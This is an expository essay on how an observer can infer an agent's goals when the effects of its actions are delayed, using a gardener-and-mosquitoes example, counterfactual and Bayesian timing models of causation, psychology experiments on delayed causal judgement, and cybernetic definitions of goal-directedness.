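# Attributing goals to agents when the effects of their actions are delayed

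## What the observer has to decide, and the causal ideas needed

To attribute a goal to an agent, whether a person, an animal, a company or a machine, is to judge from outside which outcome it acts to bring about. The evidence is usually what the agent did and what resulted, and the results take time to appear. An observer who watches for a limited period, the evaluation window, may miss an action's delayed effects, which come late in the window or after it closes and may be the ones the agent was trying to produce.

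In a hypothetical case, a gardener plants flowers beside a pond in spring. An observer watches through the summer and leaves in autumn, when there are as many mosquitoes as the year before. The next summer there are far fewer.

The gardener is fictional, but the mechanism is plausible. Ecologists traced most of it in an experiment on ponds and purple loosestrife, a flowering plant, which WashU's *Foundational concept of ecology tested by experiment* (2012) describes. Abundant flowers drew more pollinating insects, which drew more dragonflies. The well-fed dragonflies laid more eggs in the ponds, and the larvae that hatched changed the plankton there. Field trials have tested the step from larvae to mosquitoes. *A review of applications and limitations of using aquatic macroinvertebrate predators* describes one in Myanmar, where releasing the larvae of one dragonfly species over two to six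 months cut the population of a common mosquito by 96%.

### Three questions about one planting

The observer may want to know whether the planting caused the decline, whether the gardener planted in order to cause it, and whether she succeeded, meaning that whatever she was aiming at came about through her planting. In the simplest story the answer to all three questions is yes, which makes them easy to confuse, but small changes to the story can make the answers differ.

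| The story | Did the planting cause the decline? | Did she plant in order to cause it? | Did she succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plants to bring in dragonflies, which come and eat the mosquitoes. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She plants for the colour and gets it. Dragonflies come anyway. | Yes | No | Yes |
| She plants to bring bees to her squash, and frost kills the squash. Dragonflies come anyway. | Yes | No | No |
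| She plants to bring in dragonflies and none come. A drought dries out the pools where mosquitoes breed. | No | Yes | No |
| She plants for the colour and gets it. No dragonflies come, and a drought dries out the pools. | No | No | Yes |

For any two of the questions, taken in either order, some row has a yes to the first and a no to the second. If she plants for the colour and dragonflies come anyway, the decline in mosquitoes is a side effect, an effect of the action that was not its purpose, even if she foresaw it. If she wanted fewer mosquitoes and a drought reduced them, she got what she wanted but did not succeed. One could use "succeed" more loosely to include such luck, but then the observer could learn nothing about her planting from her success.

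The questions partly depend on one another. If she aimed at a decline in mosquitoes and her planting caused one, she succeeded, unless she wanted a bigger decline. Nobody can judge whether she succeeded without some idea of what she was aiming at. The observer can't infer her aim from next summer's mosquito count alone, because the count could be the same in every row of the table.

### What the length of the window does

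By autumn the observer has seen flowers, bees, perhaps a few more dragonflies, and no change in the mosquitoes. If the gardener has kept her purpose to herself, the observer has little reason to think of mosquitoes, and so misses a goal whose outcome comes later. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that its numerical measure can be misleadingly low when behaviour is strongly aimed at a variable nobody recorded, so a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean there is none.

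Suppose instead that she announced her purpose in spring. An observer who saw the same things might now make a different error and conclude that the planting had failed, when it would succeed in another nine months.

An observer who watches for only a short time may also mistake an early side effect for the goal. Seeing that the bees did well and the neighbour's hives are full, the observer may conclude that the planter's goal was honey. This is probably the hardest of the three errors to notice, because it gives the observer an answer that the other evidence doesn't provide.

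Staying longer helps with all of these but can cause a different mistake. Over a year, a drought, a hard winter or a council spraying programme could each thin out the mosquitoes, and the observer may credit the flowers with a decline they did not cause. Gong, Pacer and colleagues (2025), in *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time*, describe the same dilemma for someone testing a vaccine. If they measure too early, the vaccine has not yet taken effect, but if they wait too long, the infection has run its course or the patient has died of something else. The choice of window can change the conclusion, and choosing well takes prior knowledge of the mechanism. The gardener's observer would need to know already that the dragonflies take a year to affect the mosquitoes, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out. Intuition won't supply this knowledge either, since experiments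 on causal judgement have found that people tend to prefer causes that act quickly.

### Comparing with what would have happened

The observer who stays too long compares the garden before the planting with the garden afterwards. To judge what the planting caused, the observer needs to compare next summer's garden with what it would have been that summer without the planting. Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce this kind of comparison in *Causal Inference* with two imaginary patients. Zeus receives a heart transplant on 1 January and dies five days later. If he would have been alive that day without the transplant, the transplant caused his death. Hera has the same operation and is alive five days later, as she would have been without it, so it had no effect on her survival.

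Let *A* = 1 stand for planting and *A* = 0 for not planting, and let *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) be the outcomes this garden would have in each case. Planting has an effect on this garden if *Y*(1) ≠ *Y*(0). The comparison is counterfactual because at most one of the two outcomes happens.

The "five days" in the patients' story matters because an action's effect on *Y* depends on when *Y* is measured. The planting had no effect if *Y* is the number of mosquitoes in September, but a large effect if *Y* is the number the following July. An observer who reports in autumn that planting does not reduce mosquitoes has left out the date to which the finding applies.

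Nobody can observe both *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) for one garden, so researchers compare averages over many gardens. Suppose coin flips determine which of 200 gardeners plant, and 100 do. By the next summer, mosquitoes have declined in 60 of the planted gardens and 40 of the others. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the action, is 40%. The average effect of planting is the difference between 60% and 40%, or 20 percentage points. The base rate depends on how long the gardens are watched. Over ten years, nearly every garden will have at least one summer with few mosquitoes, with or without flowers, so researchers need to watch the unplanted gardens for as long as the planted ones.

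Even a perfect experiment of this sort can't establish whether planting caused the decline in our gardener's mosquitoes. If planting never makes mosquitoes worse, then it caused 20 of the 60 declines in the planted gardens, and the chance that hers is among them is one in three. If planting helps some gardens and harms others, the chance could be anywhere from one in three to certainty, with the same counts. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, distinguish interventional questions, about what an action would do across a population, from counterfactual ones, about what would have happened in a particular case given what did happen. If someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin toss, guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on your winnings on average. But if you said heads and lost, saying tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

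The gardener deciding in spring faces the interventional question. The observer looking back faces the counterfactual one, which generally takes stronger assumptions to answer.

### Interventions and confounders

The coin was useful because it was an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. In its example, someone who sees a low flame on a gas grill learns something about the position of the gas knob, but someone who produces the low flame with kerosene and a match does not. The notation do(*A* = 1) means that someone set *A* to 1 rather than only observing that value.

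Without the coin toss, there may be a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of cigarette lighters: people who carry one get lung cancer more often, because smoking leads both to carrying a lighter and to cancer. In the garden example, suppose that half of all gardeners love to sit outdoors in the evening, and that 80% of them plant flowers, compared with 20% of the rest. Gardeners who love to sit outdoors also empty the buckets where mosquitoes breed, so mosquitoes decline in 70% of their gardens, compared with 30% of the others. Suppose also that the flowers have no effect. An observer who only counts gardens will still find a decline in 62% of the planted ones and 38% of the unplanted ones. This gap is slightly bigger than the one in the coin-toss experiment, where the flowers did work.

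If the observer has recorded who loves sitting outdoors (call this *L*), there is a remedy. Compare planted with unplanted gardens separately within each group, and then average over the groups in proportion to their size:

P(*Y* | do(*A* = *a*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *A* = *a*, *L* = *l*) × P(*L* = *l*), summing over the values *l* of *L*.

Here that gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, with or without flowers, so the apparent effect disappears. The formula relies on the assumption that *L* covers every common cause. A drought also affects the outcome, but it is not a confounder in this sense because it did not influence whether she planted. A comparison with unplanted gardens nearby accounts for it.

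The coin answers the question about causes by cutting the link between the gardener's wishes and her planting. This is a drawback for anyone interested in goals, since a person who plants because a coin came up heads is not planting to get rid of mosquitoes. On most views of what a goal is, the influences on an action that someone studying causes wants to remove are where an observer should look for the goal.

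### Mediators and blocked paths

A causal graph puts assumptions like these into a drawing. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The garden needs two chains:

planting → pollinating insects → adult dragonflies → dragonfly larvae → mosquitoes next summer

planting ← love of sitting outdoors → emptied buckets → mosquitoes next summer

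Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. For Hernán and Robins, an arrow means that the cause directly affects at least one individual, and a missing arrow means that it directly affects none. An observer who draws no arrow straight from planting to mosquitoes is therefore assuming that planting flowers affects mosquitoes only through the insects.

The insects, the adult dragonflies and the larvae are mediators, variables through which the action affects the later outcome. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease only by making blood platelets clump less. Among people whose platelets clump equally, knowing who took aspirin does not improve a prediction of heart disease, because holding the mediator fixed blocks the path from aspirin to heart disease.

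A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, and there is an exact rule for when a set of variables blocks one. Call a variable a collider on a path if two arrowheads meet there. Holding a set of variables fixed, that is, comparing only cases that agree on them, blocks a path if at least one of these is true:

- the path passes through a variable in the set that is not a collider on that path;
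- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it affects is in the set.

If a set of variables blocks every path between the action and the outcome, someone who knows the values of those variables learns nothing more about the outcome from knowing the action.

A count of dragonfly larvae in autumn, before the observer leaves, would do only part of this. It blocks the chain that runs through the insects but not the one that runs back through the love of sitting outdoors, so the observer must record the buckets too. Even then, there are two ways to fail. The flowers might affect the mosquitoes by another route, say by feeding moths that keep a colony of bats nearby. Or something might affect both the larvae and the mosquitoes. Suppose that deep ponds hold more dragonfly larvae and, for separate reasons, fewer mosquitoes. The larvae are then a collider between planting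 and depth. Among ponds with equally many larvae, those without flowers will tend to be deeper, since depth makes up for the missing flowers. Holding the larvae fixed therefore creates an association between planting and mosquitoes, and the observer has to record depth as well to remove it.

These conditions are demanding, but they affect whether the autumn count can serve as a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome. They also affect what an observer can infer about the gardener's aim. If the larvae block every path, a gardener who cares only about dragonfly larvae and one who cares only about next summer's mosquitoes may well plant the same way.

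### Four views of what a goal is

There are four views on what it takes for the gardener to have been pursuing the decline, and the causal ideas above don't determine which is right. The first treats a goal as a pattern in results, so she pursues the decline if her behaviour regularly ends in fewer mosquitoes. On the second, which MacDermott and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she has the goal if assuming so helps to predict what she does. On the third, she has it if she would garden differently once flowers stopped keeping mosquitoes down. The fourth, in the version that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defends, counts the decline as intended if it gave her a reason for choosing to act as she did.

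When effects are delayed, these views disagree on three questions: whether early results can stand in for late ones, how to tell a short-term aim from a long-term one, and whether a late outcome changes what the agent did.

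## How delay affects the judgement that an action caused an outcome

Whichever of the four views is right, an observer who wants to connect the gardener's planting with next summer's mosquitoes has to judge whether the planting affects them. Comparing many planted gardens with many unplanted ones is a good way to find out, but few observers can do this. More often, they see a single stretch of time in which actions and outcomes overlap and come at irregular intervals, and they must infer from the timing which actions produced which outcomes.

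### Dividing time into trials

Most experiments on causal judgement avoid this difficulty by giving people separate cases, such as patients who did or did not have a treatment and did or did not fall ill, which can be counted in a table with four cells. Gong and colleagues point out that someone with a recurring stomach ache has only a record of when things happened, and must decide for herself where one case ends and the next begins.

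Suppose someone takes a pill at 9 p.m. on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and has an ache at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. If she counts by calendar day, none of the three days with a pill has an ache, while three of the four days without a pill do, so the pill seems to prevent aches. If she counts from noon to noon, all three periods with a pill contain an ache and none of the other four does, so the pill seems to cause aches.

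She could defend counting from noon to noon by saying that pills take about ten hours to upset her stomach, but that delay is part of what she is trying to find out. To avoid this problem, Gong and colleagues propose reasoning from the times of the events themselves instead of from trials.

### What the timing looks like with and without a cause

Their model starts from what an observer should see if the action does nothing. In the simplest case, the outcome occurs spontaneously and unpredictably at a constant base rate λ. The wait until the next event follows an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λt) and mean 1/λ. This distribution is memoryless, so if buses came this way, once an hour on average, someone who had already waited forty minutes would still have to wait another hour on average.

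If an action has no effect, the time from the action to the next event has the same distribution as the time from any other moment to the next event.

A real cause disturbs this pattern by making events bunch together at the usual delay after each action. The model assumes that each action has some probability *w* of producing one extra event after a delay. It describes the delay with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose average and spread can vary separately. One gamma curve might describe a medicine that reliably works after about twenty minutes, and another a medicine that might work at any point in the afternoon.

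Some actions produce many events, as when polluted water makes a whole town ill over several weeks. For these the model lets the rate of events rise after the action, reach a peak and fall back. The extra rates add to the base rate λ₀:

rate at time *t* = λ₀ + the sum of the extra rates at *t* due to all earlier actions

Preventive causes work by proportion instead, removing some fraction of the events that would otherwise have occurred.

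The observer compares a causal structure S₀, in which every event is spontaneous, with a structure S₁, in which the action produces some of the events. The observer calculates how probable each structure makes *d*, the record of what happened and when, and takes the ratio P(*d* | S₁) / P(*d* | S₀). A ratio of 10 means the record is ten times as probable under S₁ as under S₀. Multiplying the ratio by the odds the observer gave S₁ before seeing the record gives the odds afterwards. The same method can compare any number of structures, including ones with several possible causes or with feedback loops.

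Calculating P(*d* | S₁) takes some work because the events aren't labelled as spontaneous or produced. One version of the model, which Gong and colleagues call event-based, considers every way of assigning events to causes and adds up the probabilities. With one candidate cause and a background, *k* events can have up to 2^*k* assignments, or 1,024 for ten events. A rate-based version needs less computation because it predicts only how many events should fall in each short interval. It works better for long records but can't easily include constraints such as a limit of one event per action.

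The observer usually doesn't know the average delay, its spread or *w* either. The model therefore averages P(*d* | S₁) over all the values the observer considers possible, and a delay can weaken the evidence through this averaging.

### A worked example

Suppose an event happens spontaneously once an hour on average, and an action either has no effect or produces the event with probability 0.8. Someone performs the action once. An observer knows that any effect will occur within *T* minutes, but not exactly when, and checks whether the event happens at least once in that time.

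P(event | S₀) = 1 − e^(−*T*/60)

P(event | S₁) = 1 − 0.2 × e^(−*T*/60)

The 0.2 is there because under S₁ the window stays empty only if the action fails and no spontaneous event occurs.

| When the observer looks for an event | Chance of one if the action does nothing | Chance of one if the action works | Ratio in favour of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 minute | 1.7% | 80.3% | 49 to 1 |
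| Within 10 minutes | 15.4% | 83.1% | 5.4 to 1 |
| Within 30 minutes | 39.3% | 87.9% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Within 3 hours | 95.0% | 99.0% | 1.04 to 1 |
| In a one-minute slot 30 minutes after the action, when the delay is known to be 30 minutes | 1.7% | 80.3% | 49 to 1 |

An observer who began with even odds that the action works would end up 98% confident after an event within one minute, but only 69% confident after one within thirty minutes. Confidence is lower with the longer window because an event is more likely to occur in it even if the action doesn't work, while the chance of an event if the action does work hardly differs between the two windows.

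The last row has a half-hour delay, but the evidence is as strong as for an immediate effect because the observer knows which minute to look at and can ignore the other twenty-nine. Uncertainty about the delay, rather than its length, weakens the evidence. The observer must choose the minute in advance, since anyone can find a minute that fits an event after it has happened.

Recording the exact time of the event does little to help an observer who lacks this knowledge. If the effect is equally likely at any moment in the half hour, the ratio for a first event at minute *t* is about 2.6 − 0.027*t*, so it never exceeds 2.6.

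An observation window can also be too short. If the effect takes thirty minutes and the observer leaves after one, that minute supports neither structure, whether or not an event occurs in it. But an observer who wrongly assumed that the effect would be immediate would count a minute without an event as 5 to 1 evidence against the action being a cause.

Repeating the action helps, within limits. A longer window weakens the evidence from each success but not from each failure. Five successes in a row in separate half-hour windows combine to favour the action by about 55 to 1, roughly the same as a single success in a one-minute window. An empty window counts 5 to 1 against the action whether it lasts a minute or half an hour.

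### Why people prefer causes that act quickly

An observer who knows nothing about the delay therefore has some reason to favour fast causes, and people do favour them. Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson (1989) asked people to press a key and judge how far this made a shape light up on a computer screen. People judged the link to be weaker as the delay between press and light grew, although at two seconds they could still tell a key that worked from one that did not. In a later experiment by Shanks and Dickinson (1991), people could do this at four seconds, which is still far shorter than a gardener's fifteen months.

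Gong and colleagues explain that flaws in the early experiments exaggerated the effect. People chose when and how often to press, and they pressed less often when the delay was long, so they collected less evidence about slow keys. In some experiments, including the one from 1989, a press also did nothing if the effect of an earlier press was still pending. Someone who pressed every two seconds with an eight-second delay would have most of their presses ignored, so a slow key really would work less often per press than a fast one. Later experiments removed both problems and people still gave higher ratings to faster causes, so the preference is real, but the early results are not a reliable measure of its size.

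People's difficulty in detecting slow causes may be largely reasonable. The experimenters usually watched fast and slow causes for equally long and added spontaneous events at the same rate to both. In these conditions, anyone who is unsure of the delay will find slow causes harder to detect. Gong and colleagues simulated records of 300 time units, each with three spontaneous events and five actions that all worked. As the average delay rose from 10 to 30 units, their event-based model gave less and less support to the true structure, even though it has a perfect memory. This is partly because delays can't be shorter than zero but can be indefinitely long. A learner who has seen five delays of 100 units can predict the next one less precisely than one who has seen five delays of 20.

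*Causal Induction from Continuous Event Streams* reports an experiment in which delays led people to attribute less to the candidate cause and more to a constant background of other causes. People who had first watched a background that produced no effects were better at discovering delayed causes afterwards. This fits the calculation, in which an event half an hour later is weak evidence only because it might well have happened anyway. The gardener's observer would likewise benefit from watching for a year or two before the planting.

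### Regular and expected delays

An observer can also learn from repetition how long the delay is, if it stays roughly the same. Greville and Buehner (2010), in *Temporal predictability facilitates causal learning*, compared fixed and variable delays in three experiments. They give the example of a driver who has heard that flashing the headlamps makes a red light change. The rumour is more believable if the light changes about ten seconds after every flash than if it sometimes changes at once and sometimes takes far longer. In one comparison, delays averaged six seconds but ranged either from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds or from 3 to 9, and people gave higher causal ratings when the range was narrower. The difference persisted whether they had two minutes to learn or four, so regular delays probably don't just speed up learning that would have reached the same point anyway.

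Theories that treat causal learning as a response to reward do not easily explain this result. In many of them, a reward loses value with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. For example, if a reward after *t* seconds is worth 1/(1 + *t*), rewards after 3 and 9 seconds are worth 0.35 in total, while two rewards after 6 seconds are worth 0.29. The irregular delays should therefore have produced the stronger response.

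An observer who understands the mechanism may also know how long the delay should be. Buehner and McGregor (2006) showed people a device in which a marble rolled down a track and tripped a switch that turned on a light. People saw whether the track was steep or shallow before the experimenters covered it. When the track was shallow, so that the marble would roll slowly, people gave lower causal ratings if the light came on almost at once than if it took a few seconds. The short delay was evidence against causation, because the marble could not have reached the switch in time.

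In an experiment, Hagmayer and Waldmann (2002) asked people whether a measure reduced the number of mosquitoes. When the measure was an insecticide, people compared fields that had it with fields that did not. When it was planting flowers, they looked at the number of mosquitoes a year later, presumably because they thought flowers would take longer to affect insects.

Whether an action seems to have worked can depend on how long its effect is expected to take. Suppose a farmer treats a field every other year, and mosquitoes are plentiful in the years with treatment and scarce in the years between. An insecticide, which is expected to work quickly, would seem to do nothing or even to increase the mosquitoes, while flowers that take a year to work would seem perfectly effective.

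Beliefs about whether all the effects have arrived can also reverse a judgement. In *The influence of temporal distributions on causal induction from tabular data*, Greville and Buehner (2007) showed people records of 40 bacterial cultures treated with rays and 40 untreated ones. In one set of records, eight untreated cultures died on each of five days. The treated cultures died either early (16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 on successive days) or late (0, 4, 8, 12 and 16). The totals were the same, but people judged the treatment more harmful when the deaths came early and more beneficial when they came late.

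Gong and Bramley (2024) repeated this with records in which most cultures were still alive on day five. They told some people that the observation had finished and others that it was still going on. People who thought it had finished again took rising deaths as a sign of benefit, while those who thought it was still going on took them as a sign of harm, since the worst was presumably still to come. An observer who leaves the garden in autumn must likewise decide whether they watched long enough to see the full effect.

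Relying on timing can mislead people about causes. In an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman (2006), people watched 100 clips of a virus spreading through four computers, A to D. The experimenters warned them that a computer might show its infection some time after catching it, so the order of appearance could mislead. A infected B, and B infected both C and D. In one condition, half the clips showed the virus appearing in the order A, D, C, B, and people tended to infer that it had spread in a chain in that order. They did so even though the other clips contradicted this, with some showing the virus in B when neither C nor D ever had it. People probably find it hard to ignore timing, even when they have good reason to.

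### Learning across long delays

Taste aversion shows that animals can connect events more than a few seconds apart. Garcia, Ervin and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water and later injected them with a drug that made them ill. The rats came to avoid the taste, although the illness began many minutes after the drink. Garcia's other experiments found that rats connect illness with tastes far more readily than with lights or noises. One interpretation, in terms of the model, is that rats are disposed to blame food for sickness and to allow time for digestion, so they have few rival causes to consider and some idea of the delay. A specialised mechanism for avoiding poison would fit the behaviour just as well.

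Results with more ordinary materials are therefore more informative. Gallistel and Shahan (2024) found that rats could learn associations across delays of up to 16 minutes, as long as the other intervals in training were lengthened in proportion. Researchers call this timescale invariance, meaning that learning is no harder if every interval grows by the same factor.

The worked example has this property too. An event within thirty minutes was weak evidence because spontaneous events came once an hour. If they came once every thirty hours instead, an event within thirty minutes would again favour causation by 49 to 1. The delay, its uncertainty and the gap between spontaneous events would all be thirty times larger than in the one-minute case, and the ratio depends only on their proportions. Gong and colleagues found the same in simulations, where support for the true structure stayed level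 when they scaled up the observation time, the gaps between spontaneous events and the spread of delays together with the average delay. A fading memory of the action can't by itself explain why lengthening the rest of the training would restore learning.

A study of people supports the same conclusion. Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2010) asked participants which of three kinds of seismic wave caused earthquakes. The true cause occurred ten times in each session and produced an earthquake 80% of the time, after about three seconds in some sessions and about six in others. Sessions with the longer delay lasted 318 seconds on average, against 169 for the shorter delay, and both kinds had four spontaneous earthquakes. Doubling the delay made no clear difference to people's ratings. The ratings did depend on how often one of the other waves came between the cause and the earthquake, which the experimenters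 set at either 35% or 65%.

A long delay therefore often makes it harder to judge whether an action caused an outcome because other possible causes, such as the garden's drought or spraying programme, can occur in the meantime. The experiments with rats show that an animal can learn across a delay. They don't show whether it then acts for the sake of the delayed outcome, which a devaluation test can examine.

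### How closely the model matches people's judgements

Gong and colleagues compared their model with human judgements from seven earlier experiments, including the ones with earthquakes, bacteria and computer viruses. The table gives the correlations between the model's judgements and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. Cells with two figures show two conditions of the same experiment.

| What people had to judge | Event-based version | Rate-based version |
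|---|---|---|
| Whether two controls trigger, block or do not affect a device (regular, then irregular, spontaneous events) | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| How the parts of a device affect one another, by activating them (without, then with, feedback loops) | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| How a virus spread between computers | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Whether A causes B and B causes C, or A causes both | 0.68 | 0.81 |
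| Whether a treatment harms bacteria, over five days | not tested | 0.94 |
| Whether a treatment harms bacteria, when the observation is finished or unfinished | not tested | 0.76 |
| Which seismic wave causes earthquakes | average pattern only | average pattern only |

The match is impressive given how varied the experiments were. In the earthquake task, both versions identified the true cause and, like the participants, depended more on intervening waves than on the length of the delay. But the correlations partly reflect choices made after the original experiments. The researchers fitted one parameter to each data set except the earthquake one, to allow for noise in people's answers. They also had to assume what people believed about the delays beforehand. For the bacteria, they assumed that people expected an average delay of three days if they thought the observation had finished and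 six if they did not. Those numbers are plausible, but nobody measured them. Four of the seven experiments came from members of the same team, so tests on new data from other laboratories would be useful.

The model is better regarded as an account of which conclusions the timing of events supports, which people approximate with limited memory and attention, than as a description of how they reason. A good match between the model and people's judgements doesn't mean that people reason correctly. In the virus task, the researchers modelled someone who ignores the warning about misleading order, because people seemed to do that. The match also doesn't mean that people carry out anything like the model's calculations. Feedback loops provide more events to learn from, and they made the event-based version more accurate but people less accurate.

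### Which of two causes produced a single event

An observer who is sure that flowers generally reduce mosquitoes may still doubt that they did so in this garden if something else could have done it first. Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), in *Time and Singular Causation*, studied how people judge such cases. They begin with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and neither ever misses. The rocks travel at the same speed, but Suzy throws slightly earlier, and the bottle shatters.

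If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle. But Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, so comparing what happened with what would have happened without her throw shows no effect on whether the bottle broke. Philosophers call this preemption, meaning that one sufficient cause produces the outcome before another can. To identify the actual cause, an observer needs to know when each cause began and how long it usually takes to produce the outcome.

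Stephan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let *c* be the cause in question and *a* the alternative, and let *w*ᶜ and *w*ᵃ be the probabilities with which each produces the outcome when acting alone. Let α be the probability that *a* gets there before *c* on an occasion when both are strong enough to succeed. If both were present and the outcome occurred, then

P(*c* caused the outcome) = (*w*ᶜ − *w*ᶜ*w*ᵃα) / (*w*ᶜ + *w*ᵃ − *w*ᶜ*w*ᵃ)

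The denominator is the probability that at least one of the causes succeeds. The numerator is the probability that *c* is strong enough to produce the outcome, minus the probability that *c* is strong enough but *a* produces the outcome first. For Billy in the original story, both strengths are 1 and α is 1, so the result is zero.

Now suppose Suzy and Billy each hit the bottle only half the time, Billy's rocks usually fly faster, and Suzy throws 550 milliseconds earlier. With the flight times Stephan and colleagues chose, her head start gives her a 20% chance of beating him when both throws are on target. The probability that Billy broke the bottle is then (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 60%. A formula that ignored timing would give 67%.

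They tested the idea with a story about a kingdom whose two watchtowers send pigeons to the palace to raise the alarm. In the first experiment, 384 people learned how quickly each tower reacted and how long its pigeons took. They then heard that both towers had sent a pigeon and rated how sure they were that a particular tower had caused the alarm, on a scale shown here as 0 to 1. When the pigeons were equally fast, the average rating was 0.75 for the tower that reacted earlier and 0.21 for the other. When the towers reacted at the same time, it was 0.83 for the tower with faster pigeons and 0.25 for the other.

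In the more demanding cases, one tower reacted sooner but the other had faster pigeons. When a tower reacted 0.8 seconds later but its pigeons were 1.6 seconds faster, people favoured it by 0.66 to 0.47. When a tower reacted 1.6 seconds earlier but its pigeons were 0.8 seconds slower, people favoured it by 0.69 to 0.42. They seem to have added the two times, at least roughly, rather than simply choosing the tower that reacted first or had the faster birds.

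Reliability changes how much speed matters. In a preregistered experiment with another 384 people, the pigeons from both towers arrived either 93% or 40% of the time. People rated the slower tower 0.23 when both towers were reliable and 0.39 when both were unreliable, while the faster tower's rating fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The formula implies the slower tower's higher rating, because a fast cause that often fails leaves more occasions for the slow one to succeed.

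These participants knew how long the pigeons usually took but never learned when the alarm had gone off. In real cases the observer often knows when the outcome happened, and this can be the most useful clue. As Stephan and colleagues note, if a painkiller usually works in twenty minutes and the pain stops after two hours, the drug may well have failed and something else stopped the pain. Their formula doesn't include the time of the outcome, but an observer could use it by asking how probable each cause makes an outcome at that moment.

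Suppose the council sprayed the neighbourhood three weeks before the mosquitoes began to decline, and the gardener planted her flowers fourteen months before. If spraying works within two days or not at all, and flowers take about fourteen months to work, the timing favours the flowers as the cause. An observer who credited the most recent action would choose the spraying, and so would one who applied a fixed cut-off. Some legal systems have used such a cut-off to limit how long after an injury a death can count as its effect.

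## The view that a goal is a pattern in results

An observer who has established that the flowers reduced the number of mosquitoes still doesn't know whether the gardener planted them for that purpose. One way to find out is to watch the results of her behaviour. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a football, which can start anywhere in the stadium and still end up in the goal. Someone who saw the ball reach the goal from many starting positions, and past many defenders, would know what the players were trying to do without asking them.

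On the first of the four views, having a goal just means reliably reaching a particular outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances, whatever goes on inside the system.

### The case for looking only at behaviour

The view took shape during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to an attempt by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build a device to aim anti-aircraft guns by forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay on purpose in general. The essay proposed to study any object by what it does to its surroundings and what they do to it, leaving out its inner structure. It defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.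 A torpedo that homes in on its target has a goal in this sense. A clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because it does not move towards a final condition.

Their main interest was negative feedback, in which a system's distance from the goal affects what it does next in a way that reduces the distance. Later philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, described the resulting behaviour without specifying the mechanism. They relied on two properties, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines roughly as follows:

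- A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
- A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

A hunting falcon has both properties, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves. The human body also has both when it regulates the water content of blood, an example Nagel used.

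Nagel added a further condition, orthogonality, to exclude cases like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this condition "somewhat obscure". The idea is that what the system does and what its surroundings do must be able to vary separately, so that physical law alone does not guarantee that they fit together. The marble fails the condition because its position and the force on it can't vary separately.

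This view has several advantages. Observers can rarely see inside the agents they judge, but they can see what those agents bring about. The same test applies to a kidney, a missile and a person. The view also avoids a long-standing objection to explaining behaviour by goals, that a goal comes after the behaviour and so can't cause it. A pattern across many occasions doesn't need a cause that works backwards in time. Results can also correct a mistaken account of what something is for. Tugby cites a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

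### Sommerhoff's definition

The most careful version of the view comes from the systems theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called the pattern directive correlation, and his definition refers to three times:

- At *t*₀ there is some condition *C*, which he called the coenetic variable.
- At *t*₁, later, the system makes a response *R* in environmental circumstances *E*.
- At *t*₂, later still, the goal *G* occurs.

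The response *R* is directively correlated with the circumstances *E*, with respect to *G*, if two things are true. First, *C* affects both *R* and *E*, so that if *C* had been different, within some range, both would have been different too. Second, the pairs of *R* and *E* that result from the different values of *C* all lead to *G*, while mismatched pairs do not.

For an anti-aircraft gun, *C* is the course the pilot has taken, *R* is where the gun points, *E* is the aircraft's path while the shell is in the air, and *G* is a hit. If the pilot had taken another course, the gun would have pointed somewhere else and still hit the aircraft. With its original aim, the gun would have missed an aircraft on the new course.

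Under this definition, the goal always comes after the response, with no limit on how long after. The shell takes seconds, but the definition would work equally well for an outcome fifteen months away.

Suppose the gardener plants either loosestrife, which needs wet soil, or lavender, which needs dry soil, every spring. The winter's rainfall (*C*) determines whether the edge of the pond is waterlogged (*E*), and she also looks at it when she decides what to plant (*R*).

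| What she plants | If the pond's edge is waterlogged | If the pond's edge is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Loosestrife | Flowers thrive, and mosquitoes decline the next summer | Flowers die, and mosquitoes do not decline |
| Lavender | Flowers die, and mosquitoes do not decline | Flowers thrive, and mosquitoes decline the next summer |

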